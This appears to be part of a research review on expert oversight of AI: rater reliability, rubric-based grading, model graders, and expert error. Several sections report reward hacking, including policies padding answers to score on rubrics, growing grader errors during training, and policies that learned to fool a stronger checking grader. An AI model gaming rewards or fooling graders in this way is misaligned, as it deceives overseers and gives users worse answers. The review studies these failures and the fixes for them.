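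Some studies report much higher reliability because they average several experts' ratings. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the average ratings of five experts had reliabilities from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on what they were rating. A standard formula relates the reliability of an average of k raters to the reliability of one rater, r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

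Working backwards gives estimated reliabilities of about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert's ratings in that study. A developer who buys one rating per answer gets this lower, single-rater reliability, even from the same experts.

### Standards that experts cannot fully explain

A rubric depends on experts being able to describe what they look for. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested whether such descriptions help a model reproduce an expert's scores. Nine experts in language technology and IT scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They later described their professional backgrounds and how they assigned scores, and explained their scores on some examples.

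The researchers then adapted an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate each expert, using AlphaEdit, a technique for making small, targeted changes to what a model has learned. When they used only the expert's background, the model gave exactly the same score as the expert 20% to 39% of the time. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered this rate for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points. When the researchers also added the reasons, the model still did worse for seven experts than with the background alone.

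Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on tacit knowledge, which they couldn't put into words. They also acknowledge that the experts explained their criteria after scoring the proposals and may have described reasons they hadn't used. A third possibility is that the criteria were accurate but the model couldn't use them. The model was small, and researchers have mostly used techniques like AlphaEdit to change individual facts rather than to teach a way of judging.

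Experts' past scores sometimes contained information that the descriptions missed. After retraining on each expert's own scores, the model matched one expert 46% of the time, compared with 20% when using AlphaEdit and the expert's background. But for five other experts, retraining did slightly worse than AlphaEdit. When an expert can't fully put their standards into words, a developer may need to collect ratings or comparisons as well as a rubric.

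The type of judgment also matters. Across experts, the edited models matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% of scores for innovativeness. A pharmacist can explain why ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin much more easily than an investor can explain why an idea feels original, so the experiment is weak evidence about rubrics for factual questions.

Experts may also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again about three months later, and 37.5% of the scores were unchanged while the rest moved by one point. The researchers do not say how many scores this covers, but every percentage they give is a multiple of 12.5%, so there could have been as few as eight.

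Better evidence comes from a study, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from this kind of inconsistency.

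### Experts outside their specialty

A cardiologist would immediately spot the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. But the same cardiologist might be asked to judge a model's choice of drug for a lung tumour with a rare mutation. They know how cancer drugs work in general and can read a clinical trial, but may not know which drug oncologists now try first for that mutation. On this question, they are close to a layperson and may have to judge the answer by how well it reads. The familiar medical vocabulary might make the gap in their knowledge harder to notice.

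A developer who hires "physicians" to rate medical answers may be getting non-expert ratings on many of them. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians disagreed less about cases in their own specialty and found no significant effect (p = 0.40).

The test was weak, however, and it measured disagreement rather than error. The researchers didn't know the physicians' specialties, so they inferred them from the cases each physician had judged, which a language model had sorted into 26 specialties. A physician who mostly judged heart cases would count as a cardiologist. These guesses were rough, because the average concentration was only 0.42, where 1 would mean that all of a physician's cases fell in one specialty. Wrong guesses would hide a real effect, and the researchers call the test underpowered.

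### Specialists who only rule options out

Some questions cross so many specialties that no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only to rule out wrong answers. For example, a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease may still be able to say that it isn't a heart disease. The researchers call this a complementary label, which marks one option as wrong without identifying the right one.

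Their method applies to multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the option in that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer. A "no" rules out one option. The developer can then estimate the model's accuracy from the questions that got a "no":

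estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

K is the number of options, and q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the option the specialist ruled out.

The formula works because a model that picks the right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A model that picks a wrong answer picks the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. A model with 70% accuracy is wrong on 30% of questions and picks the ruled-out option on a third of those, or 10% of all questions.

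A "no" contains less information than a correct answer, so the developer needs more of them. To estimate accuracy equally precisely, the number must be larger by this factor:

1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

The developer needs nearly four times as many labels with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. The method therefore works best when there are few options and the model is already fairly accurate.

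Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on standard benchmarks. The percentages in brackets are standard deviations, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on the full set | Estimate from correct answers | Estimate from ruled-out options | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 78.0% | 78.3% (2.4%) | 77.0% (8.0%) | 78.0% (1.8%) |
| MedQA (4 options) | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.5%) | 92.7% (2.7%) | 91.9% (1.1%) |
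| GPQA (4 options) | 59.5% | 64.2% (4.4%) | 59.2% (9.4%) | 65.1% (3.3%) |

The first two estimates used 300 labels each, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimate added several ruled-out options for every correct answer and gave more weight to the more precise estimate. It varied least between samples but wasn't always closest to the accuracy on the full set.

Two existing search programs, ADAS and AFlow, also used these labels to improve AI systems without retraining a model. They proposed different workflows, each a sequence of prompts and model calls for answering a question, and kept those that scored best on ruled-out options. On questions from science, mathematics and medical abstracts, the resulting workflows were more accurate than several designed by hand.

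The size of that improvement is uncertain. The researchers ran each search with both q and the corrected accuracy estimate, and reported the better result. On the science questions, ADAS reached 47.2% with q and 42.4% with the corrected estimate. The correction can't change which of two workflows scores higher on the same questions, so the 4.8-point gap probably comes from chance or from how the search program uses the scores.

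No specialists took part in the experiments. The researchers generated every label from the benchmarks' answer keys, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show that cardiologists can reliably rule out heart disease. To do that, a cardiologist has to recognise every heart condition that could explain the symptoms, including unusual ones.

If specialists mistakenly rejected 10% of the correct answers in their own fields, the estimated accuracy in the four-option example would fall from 70% to about 64%. The method also assumes that the developer chooses specialists at random and that their fields don't overlap. The correct answer must be among the options, so the method is hard to apply to open-ended requests such as the question about the sore knee. Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open-ended problems into multiple-choice ones, for example by asking each engineering team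 whether a software fault came from its component.

### The cost of more reliable ratings

If experts' errors are random, a developer can reduce them by paying for more opinions and averaging them. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) assumes in a cost estimate that a medical expert takes five minutes per rating and charges $500 an hour, which is well above the rates Mercor advertises for physicians. On those assumptions, one rating costs about $42 and five ratings of the same answer about $208. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.37, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.75.

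Five minutes may be enough to check a short answer about a drug, but Unell and colleagues note that some cancer-related labelling tasks take several hours. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between getting more opinions on each answer and having more answers rated. Rating more answers may be better for training a reward model if the raters' errors are random, since random errors partly cancel out across the dataset. Second and third opinions matter more for a test set, which needs a dependable verdict on each answer.

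Unell and colleagues try to estimate how well a model grader agrees with people while using less of experts' time. They draw 20 random samples of answers, and experts rate only the one on which the grader's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with those models across the whole dataset. On average, this method needed 32.5% fewer ratings than random selection to reach the same accuracy. But it beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials, so a developer who uses it once can't count on a better estimate.

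Experts paid per task also have a reason to rush or to paste in a chatbot's verdict. None of the studies here measures how often this happens, and agreement statistics may not reveal it. If two experts rush and accept nearly everything, their raw agreement will be high, though their kappa should be low. If they copy verdicts from the same chatbot, both measures can be high, and their ratings will contain the chatbot's mistakes.

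## Model graders and the exploitation of rubrics

Experts can't grade every answer a policy produces during training, so developers use a model grader. The grader either applies an expert's rubric or imitates verdicts that experts gave on a smaller set of answers.

### How expertise drops out along the way

The pharmacist's rubric for the man with the sore knee, who takes warfarin, can be exploited because it rewards answers for warning about bleeding but penalizes them only for saying that he can take ibuprofen.

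The pharmacist wrote the rubric after reading an answer about ibuprofen, so she may not have thought of naproxen, a similar painkiller that is also risky with warfarin. In that case, an answer that recommends naproxen loses no points, though she would object if she marked it herself.

The grader can also misread what she did write. If an answer says that ibuprofen sometimes irritates the stomach but doesn't mention warfarin, a lenient grader might accept that as the warning about bleeding.

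Training makes both problems more common. If answers that recommend naproxen score well, the policy writes more of them. A grader that made few mistakes on the policy's early answers may therefore make many on the later ones.

Experts don't have to write down every standard for a grader that learns to imitate their verdicts, but like any reward model, the grader may learn to favour long answers or a particular tone.

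### How closely graders match experts

Developers can calibrate a grader by adjusting it until its verdicts agree with those of experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. Senior experts judge model answers in interviews and explain their reasoning, and a small group turns the explanations into written standards. Other experts apply the standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settles any disagreements to produce gold labels. The researchers then refine the grader until it matches the labels about as well as experts match each other, or stops improving. They keep the standards fixed at this stage and change only the grader to bring it closer to the experts' judgments.

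They tested the method on answers about the news. One grader sorted cited sources into six types and flagged state-controlled outlets. On about 150 sources not used for calibration, its F1 scores were 0.81 for the types and 0.97 for the flags. F1 combines the share of a grader's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. Another grader, which judged whether answers were politically neutral, scored 0.86.

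The researchers also asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own rubrics for source quality, giving them example answers but no expert labels. The calibrated grader, which also ran on Claude Code, had a kappa of 0.79 with experts on which sources were bad. The kappa was 0.03 for the uncalibrated Claude agent and 0.30 for Codex.

This shows that a capable model doesn't reproduce experts' standards by default, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because nobody had told the agents that the experts counted commercial, informal and state-controlled sources as bad. The agents might have done much better with the written standards alone, a condition the researchers didn't test. Even the calibrated grader had a correlation of only 0.37 with experts on the overall sourcing of an answer.

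Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBench v4*, report closer agreement in medicine. Their grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored answers to Chinese medical questions on a scale by comparing them with reference answers. A panel of 1,000 clinicians scored about 20% of the items using the same criteria. The researchers report that kappa exceeded 0.82 "on key tasks", but they don't name these tasks or give figures for the rest.

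*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement. In the study, 149 American physicians compared answers to questions in their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a clinical tool. The three general models then made the same comparisons, without a rubric or reference answer.

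The researchers ranked the four systems on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well each model's rankings matched the physicians'. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers much more favourably than the physicians did.

Ranking four systems on each of five qualities means ordering 30 pairs. Assuming no ties, Gemini ordered 22 pairs as the physicians did, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 12, while guessing would match about 15. Combining the three models gave a tau of −0.07, which corresponds to 14 matching pairs.

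Some of those pairs were nearly tied. The physicians preferred Claude and Gemini to their rivals about equally often on accuracy, so a grader that swapped the two made no serious mistake. The model graders and physicians generally agreed that OpenEvidence was the best system. But the company behind OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the survey, which only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed.

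### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the task, since deciding whether an answer contains a specific point is easier than deciding which of two long answers is more useful to a physician. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, graders judged whether answers met individual criteria written by experts. Two of the three graders agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.60 and 0.59, respectively).

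Agreement also varies within a single field. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a grader with four legal experts on 50 appeal judgments written by models. Their scores had a correlation of 0.77 for consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency of the facts. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), graders judged whether selected passages explained a court's decision. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly only fair (kappas between 0.2 and 0.4), and the researchers consider these figures unreliable because they cover only 30 documents.

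Reference answers help model graders as well as human raters. Ding and colleagues gave their grader a reference answer, whereas the models in the study by Feng and colleagues had to rely on their own medical knowledge.

Agreement figures also depend on whose verdict counts as correct. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement with experts of 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. When experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, any verdict matches at least one of them, so matching one expert is an easy test.

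Experts' disagreement with each other limits how closely any grader can match them. In the study by Feng and colleagues, kappas between physicians ranged from 0.09 to 0.38. Sometimes, though, a model grader may have room to improve. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts and a model graded plans for scientific experiments. The experts' grades correlated at 0.73 with each other, while the model's correlated at 0.41 with one expert's and 0.54 with the other's, though the confidence intervals overlap.

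A developer can't assume that a grader calibrated for one task will work on another, and each new check takes expert time. Unell and colleagues' sampling method saved up to $1,041.67 on one medical dataset, the cost of 25 expert ratings at the rates they assumed. But a check made before training covers only the answers the policy writes before it learns what the grader rewards.

### Grader errors during training

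In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked how a grader's errors changed during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with automatically generated rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. A panel of three more capable models from different companies marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

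On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the panel on 82.9% of criteria. It wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The strong grader agreed on 92.1%.

The researchers then looked at criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. They counted a credit as incorrect only if all three panel models rejected it:

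| Share of new credits that were incorrect | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, first check | 39% | 63% |
| Weak grader, end of training | 65% | 75% |
| Strong grader, throughout training | 15–21% | 19–28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, about two thirds of the policy's apparent new successes were grading errors. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

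The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a claim that the answer merely implied, or accepted something related in place of what the criterion required. An example of the last mistake would be accepting "may upset your stomach" as a warning about serious bleeding. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, with a similar mix of the three kinds.

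Developers can try to catch rubric exploitation by checking answers with a stronger grader, but that grader has weaknesses too. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes policies trained against graders that reason before giving a verdict. These policies also learned to fool the stronger grader meant to catch them.

Another option is to use several graders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the grader changed the trained policy even with the same rubric, and proposed using a group of graders as the reward. This should help if the graders make different mistakes. But in the study by Feng and colleagues, the combined models matched physicians' rankings less well than Gemini or Claude did alone.

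Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no grader. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable the policy finds those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising until about the end. A developer could therefore stop training early, when the gap stops shrinking.

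### Points for material nobody asked for

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the grader applies correctly. In the strong-grader medical run, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

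Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to how developers add up the points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with automatically generated rubrics. They used explicit aggregation, the usual weighted sum. They then scored the model's answers on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness was the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer stated an emergency referral clearly.

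Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

A weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for hard ones. On the pharmacist's rubric, the bleeding warning earns five points, but suggesting rest and ice and telling the man to ask a pharmacist together earn five as well. A policy that doesn't reliably identify the interaction can therefore earn the same five points with advice that suits almost anyone.

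To measure this incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for raised it by 22.7. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points gained by rewording the answer. An answer that lost its key advice but named an extra drug could therefore still score well above the original.

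They repeated the experiment in three other fields. For this comparison, they measured appropriateness with four general criteria, such as whether the answer dealt with the main request first and left out unhelpful material:

| | Medicine | Science | Dialogue | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for naming an item | +7.3 | −0.8 | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Reward for adding unrequested material | +22.7 | +10.8 | +17.9 | +18.9 |
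| Change in appropriateness after training | −28.9 | −11.2 | −7.1 | +16.0 |

In medicine, naming items and adding material both raised scores substantially, and appropriateness fell furthest. In science, where a typical criterion requires a derivation, adding material still raised scores but naming items did not.

The explanation doesn't fit writing, where unrequested material earned almost as much credit as in medicine, yet appropriateness rose. The researchers suggest that the writing model may have worked the extra material into its answers, but they leave the question open. The rubrics also differed across fields, with about eight criteria per question in science and around 30 elsewhere, so the results don't show how much the subject itself matters.

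DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both coverage and appropriateness. On HealthBench's physician-written criteria, its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a version of F1, close to the average physician's 0.65. When DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Luna compared whole answers without a rubric, both usually preferred the untrained model's medical answers. But in science, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it decided, and DeepSeek in only 1%, apparently because DeepSeek gave more weight to completeness. No scientists judged the answers, so it is unclear whether the science model got worse.

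### Repairing the reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a fix called ProRubric, which scores criteria in groups. Before training, a model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In medicine, these stages might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points.

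If the criteria are independent, making one certain to be met instead of certain to be missed raises the expected score by:

gain = group's share of all points × probability of meeting every other criterion in the group

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Under a weighted sum, meeting one more criterion always adds 0.1 to the score. Now suppose three of the criteria form a group that earns credit only when all three are met. If the policy independently meets each of the other two criteria 20% of the time, meeting the third adds an expected 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012. If it meets them 90% of the time, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24. The policy therefore gains much more from finishing a nearly complete group than from collecting isolated easy points.

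The researchers compared several repairs on the medical questions:

| Medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for staying on topic and suiting the user | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
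| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, plus the same extra criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Lowering the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, or 38%, and about half of the loss in an 8-billion-parameter model. The loss that remained with ProRubric was smaller in other domains, at 3.7 points below the untrained model in science and 0.3 points below it in dialogue.

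In medicine, asking the grader to read the whole rubric and give one overall mark produced almost the same scores as ProRubric, without any regrouping. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points and the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

ProRubric didn't remove the incentive to add material, because an answer can still make up for a failed group by completing another. Its medical answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

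A model trained only to imitate example answers did better still. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and about the same as ProRubric on coverage. Each example was the answer that scored highest on a rubric among six sampled for the same prompt. Selecting good answers with a rubric therefore seems much safer than optimising against one for hundreds of steps, though the examples may simply have been very good. However, imitation lowered the model's score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points.

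Other fixes keep the weighted sum. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy can't rely on the same easy points. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and fix faults in a rubric before training begins. It should work alongside the other methods, since any faults it fixes are gone before the policy can exploit them.

### The case for rubrics

The results from *PRBench* support the view that narrow criteria are easier to mark than overall quality, but graders still make mistakes on difficult criteria. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 graders ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. More importantly, accurate marking doesn't make up for what a rubric omits. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong grader marked most criteria correctly,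 but the answers still got worse.

A rubric doesn't have to be complete to be useful. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checklist grader that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. In another experiment it covers, reversing the criteria reduced a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out lowered it much less. The gains Bansal and colleagues found with independent graders also support using rubrics.

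Supporters can also point out that developers can add penalties. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding one criterion recovered about eight points under the weighted sum, though that criterion was nearly the same as what the test measured. Removing most of ProRubric's failure clauses lowered its score by only 2.3 points. A penalty works only for mistakes that somebody anticipates, and experts are probably better than models at anticipating them. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoiding undesirable content, more than twice the share in the automatically generated rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

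Experts could also revise a rubric during training. A pharmacist who read the policy's highest-scoring answers every few hundred steps would soon notice the naproxen and could add a penalty for it. This would be a good use of her time, because training is making those answers more common. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested such revisions, and both studied mainly automatically generated rubrics. Their results are strong evidence against long training on a fixed, model-written checklist, but weaker evidence against rubrics that experts write and keep correcting.

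Even a well-maintained rubric may miss things that an expert would notice when comparing two answers directly. Feng and colleagues cite earlier research that found such comparisons substantially more accurate than rubrics, particularly in fields that require a lot of expertise. A developer could train with a rubric and periodically ask experts, without showing them the rubric, whether the new answers are better than the old ones. In both studies of rubric exploitation, models rather than experts made that comparison.

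## What happens when models match or surpass the experts

Having experts mark a model's answers works because the experts know things the model doesn't. There is a simple argument that this can't last. Experts don't make fewer mistakes just because the model has improved, so if it keeps improving, it will eventually make fewer than they do. Experts can stay useful for longer by setting harder problems, but only while they can still write problems that they can answer correctly and the model can't. After that, more expert verdicts would add nothing, or would teach the model the experts' mistakes.

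### What an expert's verdict is worth

Suppose an expert misgrades 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. That rate is realistic, since disagreements among the HealthBench physicians implied an error rate of about 13%, if their mistakes were independent. Feng and colleagues found that physicians who compared the same two answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time, which implies an error rate of 13% to 15% on the same assumption.

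The share of the expert's "wrong" verdicts that are justified is:

share = e(1 − a) / (e(1 − a) + (1 − e)a)

Here e is the model's error rate and a is the expert's. If e is 5% and a is 10%, the model gets 50 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and the expert catches 45 of them. But she also rejects 95 of the 950 correct answers, so of the 140 answers she marks wrong, only 45, or 32%, are actually wrong.

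| Model's error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 answers | Correct answers rejected | Justified "wrong" verdicts, one expert | Justified "wrong" verdicts, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% | 94% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 79% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 65% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 26% |

With one expert, the share falls below half once the model makes fewer mistakes than she does. A majority of three experts does better because it is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same answer. If they err independently, this happens for only 2.8% of answers.

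Experts may not err independently, though. Suppose half of each expert's mistakes are ones that every expert would make, perhaps because they all learned from the same outdated textbook. When the model errs on 5% of answers, a majority vote of three experts then raises the share only from 32% to 46%, and adding more experts cannot raise it above 50%.

If raters' mistakes are random, they largely cancel out in training, so these figures show that oversight becomes more expensive, not that it reaches a limit. Catching 100 errors takes about 370 ratings when the model errs on 30% of answers, and about 11,100 when it errs on 1%. At the $42 per rating that Unell and colleagues assumed, the cost rises from about $15,000 to more than $460,000.

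The expert's approvals also remain useful. When the model errs on 5% of answers, she approves 860 out of 1,000, and 855 of those are correct. Training the model only on approved answers therefore cuts the error rate in its training data from 5% to 0.6%, even though she makes twice as many mistakes as the model. This assumes that she is no more likely to miss the model's errors than any others, which would be false if the model had learned to write convincing wrong answers.

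Shared mistakes do create a limit, because they don't cancel out. If nearly every expert gets the same 10% of questions wrong, training a model with 95% accuracy on their ratings would push its accuracy down towards 90%. The argument therefore depends on how strongly the evidence shows that experts make the same mistakes.

### Errors in expert answer keys

Some of that evidence comes from answer keys, which experts write and other experts usually review. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that over 60 mathematicians helped develop the set and that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

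In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a note in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some may have been minor, and the set had changed since 2024, but both rounds of human review had probably missed most of the errors.

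Audits of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions, also found many faults, though they counted different things. FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later put the figure at 18%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found incorrect or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions.

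Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed only 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% they didn't confirm includes questions with faults such as unclear wording or missing conditions, as well as wrong answers. Where the question or answer contained an error, correcting it raised models' accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

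These errors reflect hurried review more than the limits of expert knowledge. The Decoder reports that reviewers of the exam spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to fully check its accuracy.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, provide something close to a real test of the verdict calculation. They took 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Physics faculty and graduate researchers then reviewed each question in their own subfield:

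| Reason for the "wrong" verdict | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 86 |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 4 |
| Mistake by the model | 8 |

Only 8% of the "wrong" verdicts were clearly the model's fault. This matches the last row of the earlier table by coincidence. That row assumes a model with a 1% error rate, while about 21% of this model's attempts were still wrong after the corrections. The share was low here because the answer key was much worse than the expert in the example, with faults in at least 86 of the 202 questions.

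Many of the faults were omissions. One question from another physics test, CritPt, required the energy of a magnetic system to three decimal places but didn't specify which of two standard conventions it used. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. A physicist repaired the question by stating the convention.

CritPt also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell who is right. The published score for GPT-5.6 Sol was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions, so their physicists derived their own for 56 of the 70 problems. Graded against these solutions, the model scored 82.6% on the original questions. The slight difference between the two sets of problems can't explain the 50-point gap.

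The audit has weaknesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists looked only at questions the model had apparently failed, so they couldn't catch cases where the model had matched a wrong reference answer. They also saw the model's answers, and a persuasive derivation may have convinced some of them that the question was flawed.

### Models compared with professionals

Errors in answer keys make models look worse than they are. Direct comparisons with professionals avoid some of this problem but raise others.

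The best-known comparison in medicine is *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), in which Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The physician or model being tested starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests, and then gives a diagnosis. A separate model with the full case file reveals each finding only when asked, and invents plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. Another model grades the diagnosis using a rubric written by physicians.

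| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 playing a panel of doctors, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 playing a panel of doctors, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best physician got 41% right. The physicians worked on only the 56 newest of the 304 cases. The models' figures cover all 304, but the models tended to do better on the newest ones.

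The physicians worked under restrictions they wouldn't face in a clinic. They couldn't use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the original cases are online. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and it is hard to say how much of the gap a textbook or a specialist colleague would have closed.

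The cases were also unusually difficult. None of the patients was healthy, so the study can't show how often the models would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

More recent studies ask professionals to judge work without knowing who produced it. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), 16 physicians scored answers about 85 patients who had left hospital. They rated all four versions of an AI system above their peers' answers for accuracy and completeness.

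*MedCaseAgent* (2026) had 32 clinicians each compare five pairs of medical case reports, with one AI-generated report in each pair. They preferred the generated report more often. The paper also reports that 26 of the 32 couldn't consistently tell which report was generated, meaning that they were right about at most three of their five pairs. That is the number we would expect if all the clinicians had guessed, because a guesser gets three or fewer right 81% of the time.

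Both studies rely on physicians' ratings to show that a model writes better than physicians, so their evidence is only as reliable as those ratings. The studies also assessed written work, not patient outcomes.

There is less evidence from law. For *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Indian advocates marked exam scripts by people and models without being told which were which, though the style often made them suspect AI. The paper reports significant limitations in how models handled procedure and drafting. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an official committee marked models' answers to the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal and found many legal and logical weaknesses. GPT-4o largely overlooked these when it graded the answers, even though it had the marking criteria and the correct analysis. Newer models may be better at both answering and grading.

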